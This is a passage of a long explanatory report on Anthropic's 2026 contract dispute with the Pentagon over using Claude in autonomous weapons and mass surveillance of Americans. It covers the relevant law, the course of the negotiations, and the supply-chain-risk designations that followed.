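Drone swarms may soon be common. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement Vincent quotes emphasises speed, scale and low cost, but leaves open how much of the targeting humans will do.

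### Is existing policy enough?

One objection to Anthropic's limit is that the Pentagon already has a careful process for deciding whether a weapon is ready. Its reviewers can test the whole weapon in realistic conditions and use classified information about the enemy. Anthropic knows Claude well but much less about how a particular weapon would use it. And if Claude is as unreliable as the company believes, a proper review should reject the weapon even without Anthropic's limit.

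That depends on officials carrying out the review properly, which outsiders can rarely check. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, noted that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In October 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since addressed one gap with a provision on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

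More recent evidence suggests that good rules are not always enough. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials acknowledged that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets. Directive 3000.09 relies on the department's wider AI principles, so loose compliance with them makes it less certain that policy alone will keep an unready model out of a weapon. This does not prove that anyone broke the directive.

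A contractual limit would give some protection if the Pentagon rewrote or waived its policy. It would not replace the Pentagon's testing, which covers the sensors, radio links and explosives that Anthropic has nothing to do with.

### Will rivals hold back?

Another objection is that America's enemies will build these weapons whatever Anthropic does. In his White House memorandum, Trump wrote that competitors were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A force that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, particularly when jamming cuts drones off from their operators.

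Anthropic accepts part of this argument, which is why Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical. But fielding a drone early doesn't help if it attacks friendly troops or wastes its explosives on decoys. If tests showed that a weapon running on Claude made fewer serious mistakes than human crews in the same conditions, Anthropic's reliability argument would be much weaker. Competition with rivals is a good reason to run those tests quickly, and Anthropic offered to help with the research.

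Anthropic's refusal also applied only to its own models. The Pentagon could buy another developer's model or build a specialised system, so the refusal could not by itself prevent the United States from having autonomous weapons. Anthropic could, however, keep Claude out of them and perhaps make other developers think harder about supplying their own models.

### Would a language model steer a weapon at all?

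Sceptics can also point out that Claude is poorly suited to flying a drone or guiding a missile. Those jobs need software that reacts quickly and runs on a small computer aboard the weapon. Large language models usually run in data centres, take longer to respond and would need a radio link that an enemy can jam. If engineers would never put Claude in a weapon, Anthropic's limit had little practical effect.

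The objection has some force for the weapon itself, but less for the decisions that lead up to an attack. A language model could read intelligence reports, choose targets, assign a weapon to each and send the orders, while simpler software flew the weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat this chain of software as a weapon system in its own right. Hegseth's Agent Network project, which includes plans for "kill chain execution", makes such a use easy to imagine.

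The current directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so officials might argue that planning software needs no senior review even when its output goes directly to a weapon. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover that software more clearly than a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", because it applies to the whole operation, whichever machine picks the target.

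## Why did Anthropic refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans?

Anthropic's main worry was that Claude would be effective at mass surveillance. Federal agencies can already buy records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with, usually without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to compile a file on every person in those records, but Amodei wrote in his February statement that powerful AI could do so "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that to the extent such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

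He also made a smaller argument about reliability, that using Claude for this work could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An AI agent asked about one suspect might also gather records on the suspect's relatives and neighbours. Better engineering could fix that problem, but it would make the main worry worse, since a more capable model would build more complete files. So there is no obvious reason to drop the surveillance limit as Claude improves, unlike the limit on autonomous weapons.

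### What does the limit cover?

Anthropic's policy for military customers banned "mass surveillance of Americans", while Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance". Read literally, the first phrase leaves out a foreign student in Boston and the second leaves out an American living in Paris. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed with a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, counts both people as Americans. Anthropic has been less clear about whom it means. Whether the student is covered matters in practice, because the State Department already uses AI to search social media for people it thinks sympathise with terrorists.

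Neither wording restricts spying on foreigners abroad, on any scale. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Counterintelligence means catching other countries' spies, and it can involve watching people inside the United States.

According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises New York Times reporting, Anthropic offered Claude to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, for classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In return, it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans.

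That offer probably covered many Americans' messages. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners overseas without a warrant for each one. According to the ACLU and CDT, the programme had nearly 300,000 targets and collected hundreds of millions of communications a year, including Americans' communications with the targets. Analysts could then search the collection for Americans without a warrant. The two groups support Anthropic but write that its reported offer raises "important questions" about where it drew its line. Anthropic may have been more comfortable with FISA because a special court reviews the Section 702 programme, whereas no court reviews purchases from data brokers.

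### What does the law protect?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Officers looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search. But this protection applies only if the government conducts a "search" in the legal sense, which usually means intruding where a person can reasonably expect privacy.

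In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose their expectation of privacy for some records they hand to a company. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned the numbers a caller dialled from a landline. The Court reasoned that customers who share such information with a business accept the risk that the business will pass it to the government. This is called the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it strictly to smartphones, almost nothing on them would be private, because nearly everything people do on a phone passes through a company's servers.

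The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained cell tower records from phone companies showing where a suspect had been. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share them. It did not decide whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

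The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, four months after the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Police investigating a robbery had required Google to identify phones near the scene. Google's records located each phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search, and that access to all of a phone's movements gives the government "a virtual panopticon".

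In both cases the police compelled a company to hand over data, while a broker sells it willingly. This difference might matter because, as *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) explains, the Fourth Amendment does not regulate purchases on the open market, so the government may be free to buy what any business can. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough.

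Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, argues instead that the Constitution protects much of the data agencies buy. *Chatrie* strengthens that view. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if phone users keep their privacy rights when an app company holds their data, it makes little sense for those rights to vanish because the government paid for it. They also expect the courts to take years to settle the matter. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people know they have anything to challenge, and the warrant in *Chatrie* was seven years old by the time of the ruling. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not squarely decided whether buying location data is equivalent to compelling a company to produce it.

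Statutes leave the same gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to use a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications providers, but it does not cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that its data purchases also fall outside FISA.

The remaining limits are the Pentagon's own rules. A 2016 manual for its intelligence agencies lets them collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including anything a member of the public could buy, if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of their functions. A 2024 ODNI framework asks agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", where consistent with their mission. The ACLU and CDT, both advocacy groups, consider these protections weak and largely unenforceable, and the wording they quote does leave most of the judgement to the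 agency.

### From purchased records to profiles

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency wants to know who might threaten military bases in the United States. It buys three sets of records from data brokers: the movements of five million phones, the web browsing of internet users in the same region, and those users' card purchases. None of the records includes a name.

The first two purchases are realistic. DIA has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones. Military customers also bought data from X-Mode, a company whose sources included Muslim prayer and dating apps. Five parts of the Pentagon have bought access to internet traffic records that can reveal which websites Americans visit. One of the five was the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which gave Anthropic its Top Secret clearance.

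The agency then asks a model to link the records. A phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday probably belongs to the only person who lives in that house and works in that office, and property records or a social media page can supply the name. If someone used a card at a pharmacy at 6.10 pm while this phone was there, the card may belong to the same person. A few more matches like that make it nearly certain. The agency can add browsing records from the home's internet connection in a similar way, though a shared connection makes mistakes more likely.

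Finally, the model reads everything it has linked to each name and writes a summary, which might include the person's church, medical appointments, debts and political meetings. An official can then ask in plain English for a list of everyone who lives near a base and has attended an anti-war protest.

If an analyst needed an hour for each person, profiling five million people would take 2,500 analysts a year. Many copies of a model could do this work at once and update the profiles every week. AI did not create the problem, since ordinary software can match records and brokers already sell detailed profiles. But language models can also read messy text, combine records in different formats and draw conclusions from them without an analyst writing a new program for each task. One person interviewed for *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that the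 limit on surveillance used to be collection and is now "analysis capabilities".

Mistakes would also affect many people. If the model linked only 1% of the phones to the wrong name, 50,000 people would have someone else's movements in their files. As a smaller precedent, the ACLU and CDT cite at least 12 people whom American police wrongly arrested after face recognition software misidentified them.

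The law treats each step differently:

| Step | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buying location records | Disputed. No federal statute clearly forbids it, and the courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment does. |
| Buying browsing records | Disputed. *Chatrie* was about location, but its reasoning may extend to browsing. |
| Buying card records | Probably lawful, because *Miller* still leaves many bank records unprotected. |
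| Searching the records inside the agency | Lawful if the purchase was lawful. The Pentagon's rules may require approval from agency officials, but not from a judge. |
| Linking the records into named profiles | Disputed. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has addressed the use of AI to do this. |
| Punishing people for their politics or religion | Unlawful under the First Amendment. |

Under Anthropic's limit, the agency could still buy the records, since it does not need Claude for that, but it could not use Claude to build the five million profiles. An all-lawful-uses clause would allow the profiles if government lawyers approved, and agency lawyers already consider the purchases legal. Both contracts would forbid using Claude for the punishments in the last row, but by then the agency would already have a list of whom to punish. In his January essay, quoted by ACLU and CDT, Amodei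 worried about "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government".

History gives some reason not to rely on the word "lawful". For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States. It relied on a statute that let the government obtain records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials had secretly decided that almost all call records were relevant, since a few might prove useful later. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013. An all-lawful-uses clause would have allowed the NSA to use a model to analyse those records throughout that time.

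### Why would the Pentagon not accept the term?

The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". In the same post, which AP (2026) reported, he demanded to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and did not specify them.

The remark in brackets may explain much of the disagreement. If "mass surveillance" means illegal spying, analysing legally purchased records is not mass surveillance, however many people it covers. Amodei also used the term for legal activity. Parnell's denial could therefore have been sincere while the Pentagon kept the option of building the profiles in the example.

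Press accounts of the talks support this reading. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including location and browsing histories. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* describes a wider request to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their chatbot questions, search histories and card transactions. Neither account shows that the Pentagon planned to profile millions of people. It might have wanted the data for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a foreign agent had been visiting a missile base. But both accounts suggest that Anthropic's term would have kept the Pentagon from getting something it wanted.

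The Pentagon also had practical grounds for refusing. In emails reported by The Next Web (2026), Michael told Amodei that Anthropic's guardrails were "just not workable". Brokers often sell worldwide data that mixes Americans and foreigners, so an analyst tracking a foreign target might break the rule without meaning to. The Pentagon has partly solved this problem for location data. DIA keeps American location points in a separate database, which staff need internal permission to search. A contract could have required the same separation.

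A contract covering the whole Pentagon would also cover the NSA, which is part of the department, although some doubt that the Pentagon is the agency to worry about. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* notes that much of the surveillance known to the public involved the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, not the wider military.

### When does surveillance become "mass"?

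Anthropic has not published a definition of "mass", so a customer cannot be sure where the ban starts. The ban clearly covers profiling five million people but not checking the movements of one suspected spy. It might or might not cover identifying everyone at a protest of 2,000 people.

A numerical limit would not help much. In *Chatrie*, police initially received data on 19 devices, but Google held location records for hundreds of millions of people, and the police could have picked out anyone who happened to be nearby. A better test would be whether officials had a reason to suspect each person before looking at their records. That would rule out the protest search, except perhaps where officials had evidence about particular people in the crowd.

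Anthropic's reported proposal on commercial data avoided the problem by specifying a type of data instead of a number of people. This was much clearer, but it would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to check even a single suspect's purchased records. An exception for named suspects could have fixed this. The Pentagon is also used to vague rules. Its own manual relies on what staff "reasonably" believe to be necessary, a standard officials interpret every day. It probably objected less to the vagueness than to having a supplier involved in the interpretation.

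### Why are foreigners left out?

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor those of OpenAI, which negotiated its own surveillance language, prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals. She adds that such surveillance has long troubled American allies. Under programmes that Snowden exposed, the NSA recorded every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and gathered nearly five billion phone location records a day worldwide, according to press reports that the ACLU and CDT cite.

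If privacy is a basic liberty, it is hard to see why a teacher in Nassau deserves less of it than one in Miami. Anthropic's best reply is that its limit also protects democracy. The American government can arrest, prosecute and tax people in Miami, but it usually has much less power over people in Nassau. Americans are supposed to be able to vote their government out, and elections become a weaker check on it if it can find every critic before they organise. Foreign intelligence also warns of attacks, and nearly every state collects it, so a company that refused to help with it could do little work for a defence ministry.

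This explains why Anthropic put Americans first, but foreigners may still need protection. The reliability argument applies equally to them, since Claude could gather too much about a Bahamian as easily as about an American. A government can also seriously harm foreigners, especially in wartime, when it may use intelligence to choose targets. Anthropic could have supported ordinary espionage and still asked for a weaker limit abroad, such as a ban on profiling whole populations without an intelligence purpose.

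### Is privacy a matter for Congress?

Another objection is that elected lawmakers should decide what the government may do with Americans' data. If Congress has left purchases of that data legal, a company that forbids them is replacing the law with its own policy. Even people who share Anthropic's fears would prefer legislation. The ACLU lawyers Gorski and Toomey call for Congress to intervene in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, and Rosen writes that contracts are no substitute for proper governance.

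A contract is a poor way to protect a whole country, since the Pentagon can run the same records through another company's model. But Anthropic's limit doesn't prevent Congress from acting, and the current law is hard to treat as a considered decision. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, before smartphones or the modern trade in personal data. Members of both parties have since objected to the government's purchases of such data, and some have proposed bills to restrict them.

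The objection would be stronger if Congress debated AI profiling and voted to allow it, with safeguards and court supervision. Amodei could no longer argue that the law had not caught up. He could still argue that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", though he would be disputing a decision by elected representatives. Anthropic could still decline to sell Claude for that purpose, but it would find it harder to present its refusal as a defence of democracy.

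## How did the negotiations break down?

Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to drop the company, and the two sides kept exchanging contract drafts until 4 March. The Pentagon had offered wording that mentioned Anthropic's two limits, but the company believed the small print would let officials ignore them.

Much of the negotiating record is public because the government had to file Amodei's and Michael's emails in the California case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the basic order of events as undisputed. The two sides disagree mainly about a December meeting and an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor, and nobody has published a transcript of either.

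### The missile question

Anthropic's leaders met Pentagon negotiators on 4 December 2025. Michael asked Amodei, probably at this meeting, to imagine hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, with Claude able to help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

Accounts of that answer differ. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official said it was "You could call us" and placed the meeting in January. Michael said in a sworn declaration of 24 March that the answer was that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time". Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it never said it wanted a role in approving the Pentagon's operational decisions. That doesn't quite rebut Michael's account, because a company could offer to discuss exceptions by telephone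 without asking for a right to approve operations.

Amodei may have meant "you could call us" as an offer, to reassure Michael that the company would be flexible in an emergency. Michael may have heard "would have to call", a condition that could get people killed, since a missile from another continent can arrive in about half an hour. He gave his sworn account nearly four months after the meeting and two weeks after Anthropic sued, so it deserves some caution. But Albergotti reported Michael's anger on 24 February, before the lawsuit, so Michael didn't invent it for the case.

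### Amodei's January proposal

Amodei seems to have tried something close to listing emergency exceptions in the contract in advance. After weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). On 15 January Amodei sent him a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic wanted, offered "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise.

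The court quoted the email's conclusion but not the guardrails. Michael rejected the guardrails as unworkable and told Amodei, "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." This suggests that Amodei had proposed treating defensive and offensive weapons differently, which could have let the military use Claude against incoming missiles without calling anyone.

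Michael had a point, because software that tracks an incoming missile can also help find and destroy its launcher. But the Pentagon already makes a similar distinction in its directive on autonomous weapons, which exempts some defensive systems from senior review. A vendor's contract might still have needed more precise wording than Amodei offered.

The court found that Anthropic also agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions, though the judge did not list them. With only the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance left, the Pentagon could have used Claude to help design weapons or to pick targets for an officer to approve, both of which Anthropic's public usage policy forbids.

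These concessions did not settle the matter because the Pentagon wanted no vendor restrictions at all, and Anthropic still had two. Michael offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted.

### The question about a military operation

During this email exchange, the Pentagon was also growing worried about the Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Michael described the episode in a declaration dated 17 March, but the court's order does not name the executive, the contractor or the operation, or give the date of the conversation.

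Press reports link the breakdown to Palantir and the Maduro raid of 3 January. Michael discussed the episode on the *All-In* podcast on 6 March. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used its AI. Michael recalled wondering "what if this software went down" in the next such fight, and took his concern to Hegseth.

Anthropic called the inquiry routine and, according to Gizmodo, denied expressing concerns that "relate to current operations". Gizmodo also quoted a Pentagon official who said the executive had raised the matter in a way that implied Anthropic "might disapprove" because people had been shot during the raid.

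That official was describing what the remark implied, after it had passed from the executive to Palantir and then to the Pentagon. A supplier might ask whether its product was used because it wants to know how well the product worked, or because it is uneasy. A contractor with a great deal of government business would have reason to listen for unease.

Neither side disputes that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael still listed the episode as the last of several events that had raised the risk from Anthropic, and placed it after the "final weeks of negotiations". But if the press has identified the right operation, the raid took place 12 days before Amodei sent his detailed proposal.

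### The argument becomes public

Both sides also made their case in public. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", a remark the court connects to the talks with Anthropic. Amodei published his essay on AI risks the same month. By 30 January, three people familiar with the dispute had told reporters about it, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026). On 12 February, Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons with the New York Times.

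Three days later, a senior administration official said the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Tech Brew quotes a harsher remark to Axios from a senior official, who said the government would "make sure they pay a price" for forcing its hand.

The private emails were much calmer. At 10:27 p.m. on 15 February, Amodei thanked Michael for his latest message and offered some clarifications. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows that he thought some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". Both men complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press, and Amodei was unhappy with what senior officials were saying.

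In his March memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations and of growing more hostile through the press. Amodei did campaign openly for his position, and some of the unnamed sources may have been on his side. But Michael's description of a patient government and a hostile company omits that administration officials were also briefing reporters, and that at least one was promising punishment.

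### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Heck later described the meeting in a declaration, and the government has not disputed her account.

Hegseth praised Claude and said he "would love to work with" Anthropic. He did not suggest that its models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them. A person familiar with the meeting told AP that the tone was cordial but that Amodei did not move on either limit, PBS reported. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation that Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed.

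Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

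Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that his company was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a product may be essential while its maker is unreliable, which is close to what Michael said he feared after the raid. That would be a reason to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, or to replace it carefully. It is harder to see how it could justify both forcing Anthropic to supply the military and banning the military from using Claude. The threats did make sense together as bargaining, because Anthropic might lose its government business by refusing and still have to supply Claude without its limits.

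### The last drafts

The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight, before Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. An Anthropic spokesperson said the new language made "virtually no progress" on the main issues, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon had presented it as a compromise, but the spokesperson said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

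The court's account of the talks does not reproduce the draft, but an invented example shows how such a clause could work. Suppose the Pentagon promises not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans "except where the Department determines that the law permits it". The promise resembles Anthropic's limit, but the exception would let the Pentagon carry out any such surveillance its lawyers approve, as an all-lawful-uses clause would.

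Amodei privately made much the same complaint to Michael the day before Hegseth acted against the company. According to The Next Web, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

On the evening of Thursday 26 February, Amodei published a statement saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company added that it was not walking away from the talks (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*). Michael responded on social media by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had announced the deadline as 5:01 p.m., Futurism reported, though the court record gives it as 5:00.

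According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon was willing on Friday to remove some of the wording that troubled Anthropic, which relieved the company's negotiators. That afternoon, the negotiators learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. They told Hegseth's team that they could not accept this, and the deal collapsed. The account seems to draw on people close to Anthropic, so the Pentagon might describe the exchange differently. If the account is right, surveillance was the last obstacle, although Michael and Amodei had begun in December by arguing about missiles.

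At 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of making a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" by trying to strong-arm the Pentagon. At about the time the deadline expired, Hegseth posted an order to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

The White House may have taken Amodei's firmly worded statement on Thursday as a final answer. But the president acted before the deadline, while Anthropic still had time to accept or make a last offer. Its negotiators were discussing terms with Hegseth's team that same afternoon.

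### "Very close"

Hegseth had ended his post with the words "This decision is final." Michael and Amodei carried on negotiating anyway, while the Pentagon prepared the formal paperwork against the company:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Michael wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". |
| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal designation. |
| 4 March, morning | Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with updated contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." |
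| 4 March, later | Anthropic received written notice of the designation, dated the day before. |

In the email, Michael said he had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and thanked him for being fast. He said he hoped the new language would work because he was "running out of time". Nobody disputes that Michael sent the email, but he and Anthropic have incentives to interpret it differently.

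Michael may have believed that a signed contract would still persuade Hegseth to withdraw the designation, which would explain his hurry. Or he may have been using the approaching notice to get one last concession. Either way, he was prepared to sign a contract with a company he had called a security threat two days earlier. A signature would have done little to reassure someone who expected the company to sabotage military software, so the email makes much more sense if his concern was the contract terms.

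The phrase "very close" is only a rough guide to how much the two sides still disagreed, because a single sentence about bulk data could have decided whether Anthropic kept its limit on surveillance. By the time Michael wrote, the president and the defence secretary had also announced the break publicly. Even if Michael and Amodei had agreed on every word, Hegseth would have had to reverse a decision he had called final.

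Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to The Next Web, which cites reports by the Guardian and ProPublica. This is a fair reason to look closely at his conduct, but the emails do not show that the stock influenced him. He spent the morning of 4 March trying to finish a contract with Anthropic, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had wanted to push the company out for xAI's benefit.

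Relations were strained further that day when The Information published an internal memo that Amodei had sent his staff on 27 February, in the hours after the break. In it he dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". The government later cited the memo as grounds for distrusting him, but the memo cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth had signed it the day before the memo was published.

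Amodei soon apologised. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than it had differences, and promised to keep supplying its models at nominal cost for as long as the military needed them. Anthropic sued on 9 March, five days after Michael's email.

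## What powers did the government threaten and use?

The government used two procurement laws to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work, and threatened to use a third law to force the company to supply Claude. President Trump and Hegseth also issued orders on social media that went further than any of these laws. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have used milder ways to drop Anthropic as a supplier.

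### Ending the contract

The government's mildest options were to terminate Anthropic's contract for convenience or to let it expire and buy from someone else. An agency can also terminate for cause if the supplier breaks the contract, as Anthropic noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon would usually need the prime contractor's agreement to remove Claude from another company's product, although some contracts let it order changes that fall within the contract's general scope. Anthropic's own July 2025 agreement fell outside the standard procurement rules, so ending it would have depended on its terms.

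None of these steps labels the supplier as dangerous. Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business, but it could still have sold Claude to other agencies and competed for later Pentagon contracts.

### Debarment

Debarment is harsher because it bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. The normal grounds include fraud and serious failures to perform a contract. Before debarring a company, the agency must explain its reasons and consider the company's reply. If they disagree about important facts, the company can get a hearing and call witnesses. Agencies may debar a company to protect the government but not to punish the company.

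The government did not try to debar Anthropic, perhaps partly because insisting on a contract term is not an obvious ground for debarment. Debarment might also not have stopped every use of Claude. A prime contractor generally cannot give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. An ordinary Claude subscription would probably qualify for that exemption.

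### Section 3252

In 2010, Congress passed what is now Section 3252 because it feared that enemies could attack the Pentagon's networks through equipment made around the world. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier only if the risk comes from an "adversary", a word it does not define. The law's history suggests that the word means foreign enemies, but the text does not restrict it to them.

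The adversary must also be one that may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on it, disrupt it or make it work badly. This definition clearly covers a company that hides code in a radar to make it fail in wartime, but it is much harder to apply to one that openly refuses to sell its product for certain uses.

The law protects only "covered systems", which are computer systems used for national security. They include systems for intelligence work, commanding troops and operating weapons, along with the information technology the Pentagon buys to put inside them. A chatbot that staff use to draft routine memos on an unclassified network probably would not count.

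Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and find in writing that:

- exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk;
- "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

He must then notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. He does not have to warn the supplier or hear its side first.

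The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its Under Secretary for Intelligence. Congress removed a similar requirement from the statute in December 2024, but the Pentagon had not removed the one in its regulations.

If the Secretary completes these steps, he can keep the supplier out of contracts for covered systems and tell prime contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on those contracts. Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business.

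### Section 4713

Section 4713 is newer and broader. Congress passed it in 2018 after concerns about Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software, and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. According to the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the head of any executive agency can use it, so both the Treasury and the Pentagon have this power.

Section 4713 also covers far more technology than Section 3252, which is about national security systems. It applies to almost any information technology an agency buys, including cloud services, and probably to the memo-drafting chatbot.

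The definition of a supply chain risk is wider too. The risk can come from "any person", not just an adversary, and Congress added "extract data" and "otherwise manipulate" to the list of things that person might do. Every AI developer shapes its model's behavior through training, so if "manipulate" includes openly training a model to refuse certain tasks, the definition could fit nearly any AI company whose model declines a government request. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, objected to the D.C. Circuit's broad reading.

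Congress balanced this wider power with more protection for suppliers. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers must first make a joint recommendation. The agency must then notify the supplier, normally with the information behind the recommendation, and allow 30 days for a reply. As under Section 3252, the agency head must find that milder measures are not reasonably available.

An agency head can postpone the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The supplier can challenge an exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, and must file within 60 days of being notified.

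An exclusion under Section 4713 affects only the agency that orders it, but the same 2018 law set up a council of agencies that can recommend banning a supplier across the government. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that such a ban needs a separate order with its own procedure. Hegseth did not use that procedure in March, though Anthropic warned that his designation could trigger it.

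Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713. The only use it knew of under the wider 2018 law was against a Swiss company with ties to the Kremlin.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under both Section 3252 and Section 4713 on the same day, so the company had to win in two courts. The California court set aside the Section 3252 designation in August 2026, but the Section 4713 designation survived in September. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

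### The Defense Production Act

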